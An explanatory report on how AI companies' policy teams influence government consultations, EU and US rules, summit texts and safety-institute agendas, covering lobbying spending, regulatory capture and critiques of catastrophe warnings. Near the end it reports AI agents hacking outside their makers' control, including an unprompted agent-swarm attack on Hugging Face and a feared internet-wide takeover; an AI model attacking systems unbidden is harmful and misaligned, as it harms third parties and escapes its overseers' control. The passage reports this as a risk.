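# How AI company policy teams influence government consultations and safety institute agendas

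## What company policy teams do and which official documents they try to shape

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, employ policy teams to deal with governments. Some team members are registered lobbyists who meet legislators. Others write the company's responses when a ministry asks for views, or explain to officials how a new model works. These teams have tried to shape the rules, agreements and testing programmes for advanced AI models that the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have produced since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

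Some critics say AI companies use their access to officials to weaken rules. Others think the companies talk about catastrophe for commercial reasons, either to draw attention away from harms already happening or to bring in rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Defenders of policy teams answer that officials would know far less without them, since the companies hold the models and the data on how people use them. These views can all be partly true, because a company can tell an official something correct in a briefing and leave out something inconvenient.

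### A month's work

Much of a policy team's job is writing, including responses to consultations, in which a government invites public comment on a plan or question before it decides. In the United States, an agency that has not yet proposed a rule can ask questions through a request for information (RFI), and the comments go into a public file called a docket. The policy team collects answers from the company's engineers and lawyers and files a response before the deadline. Anyone may respond, but a company with full-time staff can answer every consultation that touches on AI, which a small charity rarely can.

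Policy teams also meet officials privately, in addition to submitting written comments. Anthropic's federal lobbying report for January to March 2026 lists seven lobbyists who contacted the House, the Senate and the White House Office (Anthropic, 2026). They lobbied on subjects including export controls, military procurement, children's online safety, health care, energy for data centres and the Census Bureau's budget. One entry is the docket number for a Commerce Department rule limiting exports of advanced AI technology, which shows that a company can privately lobby on a rule that is also open to its public comments.

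Companies also work through trade associations, which let them share costs and take positions under the association's name rather than their own. OpenAI and Apple, for example, are partners of the Chamber of Progress, a trade association in Washington. Its founder, Adam Kovacevich, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* that people who used to lobby on technology have "probably rebranded" themselves as AI lobbyists.

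*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, describes how companies in Brussels also pay for think tanks, economic studies and small-business groups that then make similar arguments. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation has technology companies among its supporters, estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The parent told SOMO that it would have reached the same conclusions without the money. That may well be true, but SOMO replies that companies choose whom to fund, so officials can still hear one side more often even if the analysts are sincere.

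During negotiations over the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 competition law for large platforms, the Connected Commerce Council sent voting advice to members of the European Parliament on behalf of small firms. SOMO reports that when journalists called the firms, most did not remember signing. A lobbying firm ran the group, and Google paid for its European work. The council replied that it discloses its partnership with Google on its website.

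Policy teams spend the rest of the month on drafts and briefings. Officials send out a draft and ask whether it would work, and the policy team marks it up, often with a technical reason for each change. When a ministry wants to understand a new model, the company sends a researcher to explain it. Officials are most likely to find this part of the work useful, and it is also the hardest part for outsiders to see.

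### Five kinds of official document

Most of this effort goes into five kinds of document, and a policy team's chances depend on who holds the pen.

A consultation leads to a decision by the ministry or agency that opened it. British departments publish a government response, which summarises the replies and sets out what ministers intend to do. In the United States, an agency that has proposed a rule must consider the significant comments, and a court can strike the rule down if it did not. A request for information (RFI) creates no such duty, but it comes earlier, while officials are still working out what the problem is. A company that supplies the definition may have less to argue about later. This influence over which problems and solutions officials consider at all is called agenda-setting.

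A code of practice turns a law's general requirements into steps a company can follow. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice does this for makers of general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission and the member states judged whether it was adequate. Outsiders commented on successive drafts, so a policy team could press the same point more than once.

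Companies are parties to voluntary commitments, which are legally unenforceable public promises they make to a government. A company can decline to sign, so officials need its consent to the whole text. Other groups, such as universities and trade unions, have no veto and get a say only if the government or a company asks for their views.

Only governments sign summit declarations, and diplomats settle most of the wording before leaders arrive, generally working from a draft by the host country. A company that wants to add or remove a phrase has to reach the host, or a sympathetic delegation, weeks ahead. Sending its chief executive to the summit helps with publicity and meeting ministers, but comes too late to change much of the text.

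The last type of document is the work plan of a safety institute, a state body that tests advanced AI models. The main institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A work plan sets out which dangers the staff test for, and how. The institute's leaders and the ministry above them decide this, mostly without a public consultation, but companies can still influence them through access to models. The institutes want to examine models before release (pre-deployment testing) and have mostly done so by agreement with the company. An institute that depends on this access has a reason to keep companies satisfied, even if nobody says so.

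### Influence and capture

Critics' most common charge is regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in his 1971 article *The Theory of Economic Regulation*. He proposed that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, whereas many economists had until then treated it as something governments impose on an industry to protect the public.

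The model treats regulation as a market. The state has the power to compel, which no firm has. It can hand out subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices, and an industry will want some or all of these. Politicians supply them in return for votes and money. The public would normally lose from the trade, but it is badly placed to stop it. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million households to five firms. Each household loses a dollar, too little to justify learning about the rule or campaigning against it. Each firm gains $20 million and can spend heavily to keep the rule. Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railways had longer hauls and so were less threatened by road competition.

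In that model the captured rule is usually too strict, at least for newcomers. An AI example would be a licence that costs millions to obtain, which a large company can afford and a start-up can't. Later writers widened the term to include rules that are too weak. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) counts any regulation that an industry intentionally and repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. A law with a threshold so high that no existing model reaches it could be as much a product of capture as the expensive licence.

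The conservative columnist Timothy Carney objects to the word "capture", arguing in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that big companies have no need to capture AI rules because they created them. The distinction matters because "capture" suggests that somebody later distorted a sound rule, and a person looking only for such distortion would miss a rule that industry had designed from the start. The wider definition covers both kinds of rule.

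Influence is a much bigger category than capture. A company has influence whenever its action changes a decision. Imagine a draft rule that defines a powerful model so loosely that it takes in ordinary spreadsheet software. A company points this out, the agency fixes it, and everyone is better off, the company included. For capture, two things have to be true together: the industry's influence produced the outcome, and the outcome is against the public interest. A weak rule that ministers wanted anyway fails the first condition. The second is harder, because people disagree about what the public interest in AI is, and someone who fears that regulation will slow medical research will see rescue where a critic sees capture. (Proving the first is difficult too, since officials and companies often simply agree.)

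A subtler version is information capture, in which an industry gains influence by controlling the amount, content or complexity of the information officials rely on. A company that sends an understaffed office hundreds of pages of technical material may get its way, even if all of it is accurate, because no one else has time to check it.

### How much the companies spend

Lobbying spending is the easiest part of this work to measure, though the figures are less clear-cut than they look. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news arm of the Washington watchdog group POGO.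 That was 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier.

The $7.5 million is probably somewhat high. The growth rate implies about $4.7 million for the third quarter of 2025, but the individual figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI add up to $4.1 million at most. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) put Nvidia at $1.9 million in that quarter, and Anthropic reported $1.01 million. OpenAI must have spent less than $1.2 million, which Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gave as the company's record, set in the second quarter of 2026. A likely explanation is that the higher figure counts fees paid to outside lobbying firms twice, since a company's own total should already include them, as LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains.

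Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to LegiList. Meta's spending has barely changed in a year ($5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025), and much of it is unrelated to AI. The biggest companies also lobby on digital taxes, privacy, content moderation and copyright, according to Axios.

The four companies account for a small share of federal lobbying spending. All organisations reported $5.33 billion in 2025, and the four companies' latest quarterly total is about 1% of that year's quarterly average. Lobbying on AI extends beyond these four companies. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* calculated that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. More than 3,500 federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked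 on AI that year, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen cited in TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026).

The money mostly pays for lobbyists, who often know the offices they contact. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* reports that six companies, including the four above, paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. That is more than one for every two members of Congress. All seven lobbyists listed in Anthropic's report for early 2026 had previously worked in Congress, the White House or a federal department, and one had been a congressman's deputy chief of staff until that January.

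The usual figure for the technology industry's lobbying spending in Europe is €151 million in 2025, up 55% since 2021. It comes from a study by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which TechCentral.ie reported. According to SOMO, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on lobbying in Brussels that year. Neither figure separates out lobbying on AI.

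### What the registers leave out

American lobbying reports list the total spent on lobbying, the subjects raised, the lobbyists and the institutions they contacted. They do not have to include meeting dates, the officials who attended or what the company asked for. Anthropic's report shows that its lobbyists raised export controls, but not whether they wanted them tighter or looser.

The larger gap comes from how the law defines lobbying. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying need not register as a lobbyist. Contact with the executive branch counts only when the official is senior or a political appointee, which excludes most of the technical staff at a safety institute. The Act also exempts comments in a public docket, answers to an agency's published request for views, and information that a covered official has asked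 for in writing or in person. A company could therefore answer every request for information, lend its scientists to an institute and comment on its test methods without having to include much of this work in its reported lobbying totals. The docket comments are public anyway, but conversations with the institute generally are not.

States keep their own lobbying records. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reported that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025. Election spending is also recorded separately. Issue One counted at least three new super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections) funded by large technology interests in the third quarter of 2025.

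Britain requires consultant lobbyists to register but not companies' own policy teams. Government departments publish lists of meetings held by ministers and their most senior officials, with a few words on the purpose. The EU's Transparency Register covers in-house teams but relies on what organisations declare about themselves, and it can miss a great deal of lobbying done through third parties. In September 2021, during negotiations over the Digital Markets Act, the Atlantic Council invited the EU's justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner discussion with Apple. The Atlantic Council is an American think tank that receives money from Apple. SOMO reports that no notes exist. The think tank confirmed the event and said it aimed to bring policymakers, industry leaders and experts together.

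### Main events, 2022 to 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- July 2023: seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launches its safety institute.
- May 2024: sixteen companies sign safety commitments at the Seoul summit.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force; OpenAI and Anthropic sign testing agreements with the US institute.
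- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- February 2025: Paris hosts a summit; the White House invites comments on an AI Action Plan; Britain renames its institute.
- June 2025: the US institute becomes CAISI.
- July 2025: the EU publishes its Code of Practice, and the White House its Action Plan.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- June 2026: the Commerce Department imposes export controls on Anthropic, whose newest models go offline.
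- October 2026: the Federal Trade Commission confirms subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI.

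## The view that companies have steered governments toward weak rules

In 2023 governments were discussing how to restrain advanced AI. Two years later President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, and the European Commission was proposing to loosen parts of the AI Act before they had taken effect. Many critics think AI companies brought about much of this retreat, with willing help from officials. These critics include the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies. A team led by Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin has written the most detailed academic version of this argument.

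### Delay, exemption and self-regulation

Delaying a law is usually enough for a company, because it can sell its products without restriction in the meantime and keep lobbying for changes. Meta asked the European Commission to pause the AI Act, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing part of it by almost a year and a half, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026).

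The same proposal would make exemptions harder to check. Under the Act, a company can decide for itself that a system used in an area such as hiring is not high-risk, and so avoid the strictest duties. It must then list the system in a public database. The Commission proposed to drop this listing requirement, as two trade associations had asked. Corporate Europe Observatory had made similar complaints while the Act was being negotiated. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) it accused American companies of securing exemptions for key products, and in *Byte by byte* (2023) it described a push, backed by large member states, to limit the rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT.

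Companies can also offer voluntary commitments in place of binding rules. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* (2025) argues that most government work on AI safety has been voluntary and led by industry, and that companies resisted once legislators tried to make some of it binding. Its main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers for a narrow class of advanced models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against the bill. Anthropic first opposed it, then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned Governor Gavin Newsom about the bill's effect on California's innovation economy, and he vetoed it.

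This is probably the best American example for the critics, because the bill was fairly mild and the companies had spent the previous year asking for regulation in general terms. It is weaker evidence that the companies decided the outcome. California politicians have their own reasons to protect one of the state's biggest industries, and someone can sincerely want regulation but dislike a particular bill.

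The critics also blame governments, since officials choose whom they meet. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda?* (2026) summarises Corporate Europe Observatory's count of meetings held by the 13 European commissioners involved in "simplifying" EU law. Business groups accounted for 84% of the meetings in 2025 and civil society organisations for 7.8%. The Commission also ran 22 "Reality Checks", confidential sessions on which rules to simplify, seven of them with only business participants. These figures cover all industries. For AI alone, Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reported that 66% of the meetings members of the European Parliament held on the subject in 2023 were with corporate interests, up from 56% between 2019 and 2022.

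Meeting counts measure access, which doesn't always change decisions. Commissioners will naturally ask businesses which rules are expensive to follow, but if they hear from almost nobody else, they may get a poor idea of what the rules are for.

### Innovation and the national interest

Companies usually say that regulation stifles innovation or will leave the country behind its rivals, and they rarely ask for weak rules explicitly.

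SOMO describes how Google used the first argument against the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, a companion law meant to make online platforms safer. A leaked company memo set out a plan to "reset the political narrative" with help from academics and think tanks. Before the Commission published its proposals, a report funded by Google warned that the EU would lose two million jobs and €85 billion in GDP under the new rules. A former chief competition economist at the Commission quickly rejected the figures. In response to the AI Act, the trade association DigitalEurope added a geopolitical version of the argument, warning that the EU risked falling further behind the United States and China.

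In Washington the national-interest argument has mostly been about China. The AI Now Institute notes that the argument had taken hold before Trump returned to office. In October 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called for investment in AI to strengthen the country's position against China. That month the Biden administration also recast a public computing scheme for researchers, originally meant as a counterweight to the big companies, as a project for national competitiveness. The Trump administration went further and presented regulation itself as a way to lose the AI race with China. The institute's *Artificial Power* argues that the idea of an arms race benefits the industry by attracting government support and averting scrutiny.

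The argument that safety rules would lose ground to China is hard for an official to answer. An official can estimate what a safety test would cost and weigh that against the harm it might prevent, but nobody can say how much ground one test would lose. The argument therefore works about equally well against a small rule and a large one.

The argument that regulation hinders innovation could still be correct about some rules, and plenty of people believe it without any prompting from a company. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended "permissionless innovation". R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his position as letting experimentation go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. AI Now replies that good regulation can help innovation by giving companies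 a stable environment and letting new firms compete.

### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to document the critics' case. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation. The team used these discussions and earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories.

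| Category | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | Lobbying; private meetings outside lobbying rules; political contributions; economic threats to governments |
| Conflicting involvement | The revolving door (people moving between government and the companies it regulates); helping to write rules without a legal mandate; officials owning stakes in companies they oversee |
| Market influence | Setting standards through industry consortia; setting them through a monopoly; recruiting small firms to oppose a policy; economic threats to competitors |
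| Elusion of law | Disregarding laws; misinterpreting them; relocating labour; moving to places with weak rules; retaliating against whistleblowers or authorities; bribery |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | Sponsoring events; funding research and education; publicity campaigns; hype; playing the victim; playing down harms; speculative studies; ethics washing (claiming to guard ethics without acting on it); governments adopting industry's framing; presenting private interests as public ones |

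The team tested the list on 25 articles drawn at random from 100 that the researchers had collected themselves. For the count, it used 75 Reuters articles from three periods: the Bletchley summit and the last negotiations over the AI Act, the Seoul summit, and the Paris summit. Two people read each article separately, recorded the mechanisms and the arguments used to justify them, and settled their differences by discussion.

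They found 249 instances, 79 in the first set and 170 in the second. Of the 75 Reuters articles, 64 contained at least one. The two most common categories were "epistemic and discourse influence" and "elusion of law". Companies disregarded existing laws in 17% of all the articles and misinterpreted them in 14%. These were mostly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Ten cases involved a prominent person going through the revolving door between government and industry (six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France), and in four of those an official held a stake in a company while in office.

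Just under half of the articles, 49, contained an argument that served to justify capture. The most common was "regulation stifles innovation", in 16% of all articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15%. National interest was third and competitiveness fourth, at 12%. The competitiveness argument often appeared alongside a government adopting industry's framing, a combination Birhane and colleagues found in eight articles.

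The totals depend heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set but only 3% of the Reuters set. The researchers built the first set from stories about regulation and capture, so a high figure there means little. They chose the Reuters articles more systematically, but still kept only those with certain words in the headline, such as "OpenAI", "Musk", "antitrust" and "regulation". That may partly explain why disputes over competition law feature so heavily. Reporters also seldom hear about briefings in which a company corrects an official's mistake or quietly obtains an exemption, so the count could be too high or too low.

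The categories are also open to argument. Before discussion, the two readers had recorded the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. Some of the mechanisms involve no public decision, which puts them outside the usual definition of capture. For example, a company that trains a model on copyrighted books may be breaking the law, but it hasn't changed the law. The scheme also doesn't distinguish between a minister who adopts industry's framing and dismisses the alternatives because of capture and one who does so because they believe in deregulation.

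Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study is descriptive and does not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms it lists affected any rule. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers add that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. Yet they conclude in the paper that policymakers should treat the problem as an emergency. That may be right, but showing it would take other evidence. The list is most useful as a guide to what to look for in a particular decision.

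### What policy experts described in 2024

An earlier study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), drew on 17 interviews with people who had observed the lobbying closely. The interviews took place in January and February 2024 and included one current and one former congressional staffer, as well as academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, most of them in the United States. The team did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so the companies' own account is missing. The interviewer also showed people a list of possible channels of influence before asking which mattered most, which may have raised the counts for some channels.

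Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews. An AI ethics researcher said that attention to the text and images chatbots produce had let police, military and surveillance uses go ignored. A think tank executive thought that companies' voluntary commitments were in effect setting the agenda for regulation. The former congressional staffer described a subtler version, in which companies prefer to argue over technical details. The staffer compared this to disputing a strategy with the military using the military's own statistics, because the military knows far more of them and can always produce new ones.

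Advocacy, meaning direct contact such as private meetings, dinners and panels, came up in 13 interviews. One researcher said elected officials more or less have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. A current congressional staffer said trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private.

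Academic capture came up in ten interviews. Universities often cannot afford the computing power to study large models and have to borrow it from companies, which can tilt research toward questions the companies care about even if no one is dishonest. The former staffer pointed out that a company can support academics who already agree with it, without paying anyone to change their mind. The ethics researcher remembered asking a small group at an academic conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

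Experts in nine interviews brought up information management, in which companies withhold unhelpful facts or release flattering ones. One example was OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. Only one interviewee mentioned the opposite problem, companies giving officials more material than they can read. The experts seem to have worried more at that stage about officials knowing too little.

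Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them, an economist, thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

Even so, most interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against that conclusion. One reason is that there was little policy to capture, since no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Another is disagreement about what the rules should achieve. The interviewees named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than half the interviews.

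### What has changed since 2024

Much of the policy made since the interviews has gone the way the interviewees feared. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that autumn. In February 2025 the European Commission withdrew a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI, and nine months later it proposed the changes to the AI Act. The Trump administration adopted the innovation argument as official policy, and governments as well as companies made that argument at the Paris summit.

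Some governments and other industries also pushed for weaker rules. PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, noted in 2026 that Poland and Denmark favour deregulation. Even Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which compared the Commission's proposals with lobbying papers line by line, concluded that one change, a loosening of the EU's limits on automated decisions about people, was driven mainly by insurers rather than technology companies.

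Companies do not always get the rules they want. In July 2025 the US Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, which many technology companies had wanted. In the AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, co-executive director Amba Kak credits a much broader coalition in favour of regulation. The victory was incomplete, since Trump later signed an executive order aimed at stopping states from regulating AI.

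### Remedies and what they would cost

Both papers recommend more disclosure, stricter ethics rules and a larger role for groups outside industry. Wei and colleagues emphasize expertise most. They propose funding technical staff in government, including at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI, and finding independent funding for academics and auditors. They also propose involving civil society before officials have a draft, because the first draft determines much of what follows. Their interviewees mostly doubted that transparency would be enough. One expected that publishing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly.

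Birhane and colleagues borrow more from the campaign against tobacco. They cite proposals to separate public from private interests and to set binding rules for how officials deal with industry, and OECD advice on including a wider range of people in decisions. Because they think governments are part of the problem, they doubt that officials will adopt such safeguards unprompted, so they also look to lawsuits, protests, trade unions, investigative journalism and independent audits.

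One objection is that some of these measures would cut off contact that governments need. Learning what an unreleased AI model can do without talking to the company that built it is much harder than learning that smoking causes cancer without a tobacco company's help. Drug regulation is a closer comparison, because regulators can demand a company's trial data and have the staff to check it. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest reporting requirements, which would make officials less dependent on what companies choose to tell them. They also warn that limits on moving between government and industry have to be balanced against the state's need for people who understand the technology.

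More expertise might not produce stricter rules, either. The former congressional staffer told Wei's team that technically trained staff sometimes made the most extreme kinds of regulation less likely. Companies have helped pay for some of these posts, so a critic could call this effect capture, but it could equally mean that Congress avoided some bad laws. The staffer also recalled a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information mixed with points that suited their employer, so excluding them would have kept out the useful information too.

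## The view that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them

AI companies also ask for rules. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Critics argue that the companies want rules that would shut out smaller rivals, or want to draw attention away from harms AI is already causing.

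People often treat these arguments as one, but they describe different strategies. In the first, the company wants the rule to pass because it would hurt rivals. In the second, the company gains from the discussion itself, even if no rule follows. Neither argument requires the warnings to be false or insincere, since a chief executive can believe that AI might cause a disaster and also notice that saying so is good for business.

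### Rules that smaller rivals cannot afford

The entry-barrier argument applies Stigler's theory of regulation to AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) traces a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which a new technology inspires wonder, then fear, then legislation. The largest companies are best organised to influence that legislation, so it tends to entrench them. Dickinson, a law professor, would mostly leave AI to the general law on fraud, injury and contracts, which judges can adapt case by case.

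The argument works only if much of the cost of a safety rule is the same for companies of every size. Suppose testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend 40%. The start-up also has to be a real threat, since otherwise the large company is paying to stop a competitor it would have beaten anyway. And the large company has to trust that officials won't later tighten the rule enough to hurt it.

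Developers of open-weight models have a further problem because nobody can withdraw a model or cut off a user once its trained parameters are public for anyone to download and run. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can do either. A law that required every developer to be able to shut down a dangerous model would therefore ban open-weight releases in practice, whether or not legislators intended it to.

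The weak point of this view is its assumption that small companies threaten the leaders. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly even without regulation. Training a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs very little, so a company's average cost falls as it grows. Computing power, data and skilled staff are also scarce. As the economist interviewed by Wei's team suggested, a rule can't exclude competitors that these costs already keep out.

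However, Vipra and Korinek expected fierce competition just behind the leaders, including from open models, and warned that big companies might use "strategic lobbying" to deter new companies. An expensive rule could do real damage to that competition if it applied to the developers behind the leaders.

Some safety rules apply mainly to large developers. California's SB 1047 covered only the largest ones. SB 53, a 2025 California law that Anthropic supported, reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company trying to crush start-ups would be unlikely to support a law that mostly exempts them.

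The people who make the entry-barrier argument often have interests of their own. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In October 2026, start-up founders and investors at San Francisco's Tech Week celebrated the White House's hands-off policy, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026). That fits the idea that small companies expect regulation to hurt them, but almost any business would rather avoid a new cost.

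### Drawing attention away from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the distraction argument to the Associated Press in the story that ABC News carried. She said people were again discussing existential risk while giving less priority to present dangers, and noted that armies already use AI systems to kill people. The story also listed three subjects that are less comfortable for the industry: the environmental effects of data centres, hacking by AI agents that companies had failed to control, and mass surveillance.

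The argument is that officials have limited time, so a committee that spends its autumn on superintelligence has fewer days left to examine software used in hiring. Companies may well prefer that committees focus on superintelligence, because a disaster that hasn't happened has no victims who can sue, and preventing it may not require changing products already on sale. The ethics researcher in Wei and colleagues' study had a similar worry about the attention paid to chatbots' output.

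The argument's doubtful assumption is that concern about one kind of harm reduces concern about another. A legislator alarmed about AI agents attacking power stations might also become more willing to regulate facial recognition. Researchers have tested this assumption in experiments.

A common reply is that the companies did not invent the worry. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that people would need to keep it under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he was working on AI risks by 2016, years before the company existed. Many people who warn of disaster have no stake in an AI company, and some are hostile to the whole industry. In October 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the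 leading companies.

This refutes the cruder claim that companies invented the idea of catastrophe as marketing, but they could still exploit it. A company can hire, fund and quote entirely sincere people, and do so most when their concerns suit its interests.

### From safety research to voluntary standards

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe a third way safety talk can help a company. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. A company avoids a law when it designs a product to fall outside the law's definitions. For example, it might train a model on synthetic (software-generated) data and argue that privacy law covers only data collected from real people. Wu thought of changing the law mainly as lobbying. Yew and Judge add that technical safety work can serve the same purpose.

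Their main example is testing models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that works roughly as a set of promises to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. These promises are credible only if the tests are good enough to show which level a model has reached.

But when governments consider binding rules, the companies stress how young the science is. OpenAI told a US consultation in 2023 that methods for evaluating risks were "nascent" and that government should help to improve them. In 2024 Amodei wrote to California's governor about SB 1047 that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Government institutes and universities then join the research, some of which the companies fund. Their involvement makes the voluntary system look more scientific,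 and governments prioritize better tests and delay binding rules.

Yew and Judge compare AI safety testing with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, giving the agencies a strong incentive to rate them generously. Safety testing could become similarly generous if evaluators depend on the companies they examine.

The paper is about how companies describe their techniques and what else the techniques could achieve. Yew and Judge say they are not calling the techniques ineffective, and they don't show that any government dropped a rule because of them. The companies' two statements are easier to reconcile than Yew and Judge suggest. A test can be good enough for a company deciding whether to add a safeguard but too unreliable for a court deciding whether to impose a fine. One way to tell a sincere objection from a convenient one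 is to watch whether the company accepts binding rules as the tests improve.

Some of the paper's evidence counts against the entry-barrier argument. In its response to the first draft of the AI Act, Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the law, and the final text exempts open-source systems except in certain cases, such as high-risk uses. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for similar exceptions in SB 1047. These companies had their own reasons, since Meta releases open-weight models, but the exemptions they requested would lower barriers for open developers.

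The three arguments lead to different expectations about what companies will ask for:

| Argument | What companies should want | What they should resist |
|---|---|---|
| Entry barrier | Binding rules with high fixed costs that also cover small and open-weight developers | Exemptions for small developers |
| Distraction | Debate and rules about future catastrophe | Laws on present harms, such as surveillance and discrimination |
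| Voluntary standards | Frameworks they write themselves and evaluators they choose | Government standards and powers to block a model |

Anyone who switches freely between the rows can explain whatever a company does, reading support for a strict law as an attempt to keep out rivals and opposition to one as an attempt to protect self-regulation. The arguments are therefore worth testing only one at a time, and the autumn of 2026 offers an unusually good chance to do so.

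### The warnings of September 2026

Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government for regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he supported a voluntary slowdown.

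Amodei's reasons were that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors and that progress might soon outrun people's ability to understand and control them. He also cited an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

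His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other leading companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Third, the United States and its allies would seek an understanding with authoritarian governments.

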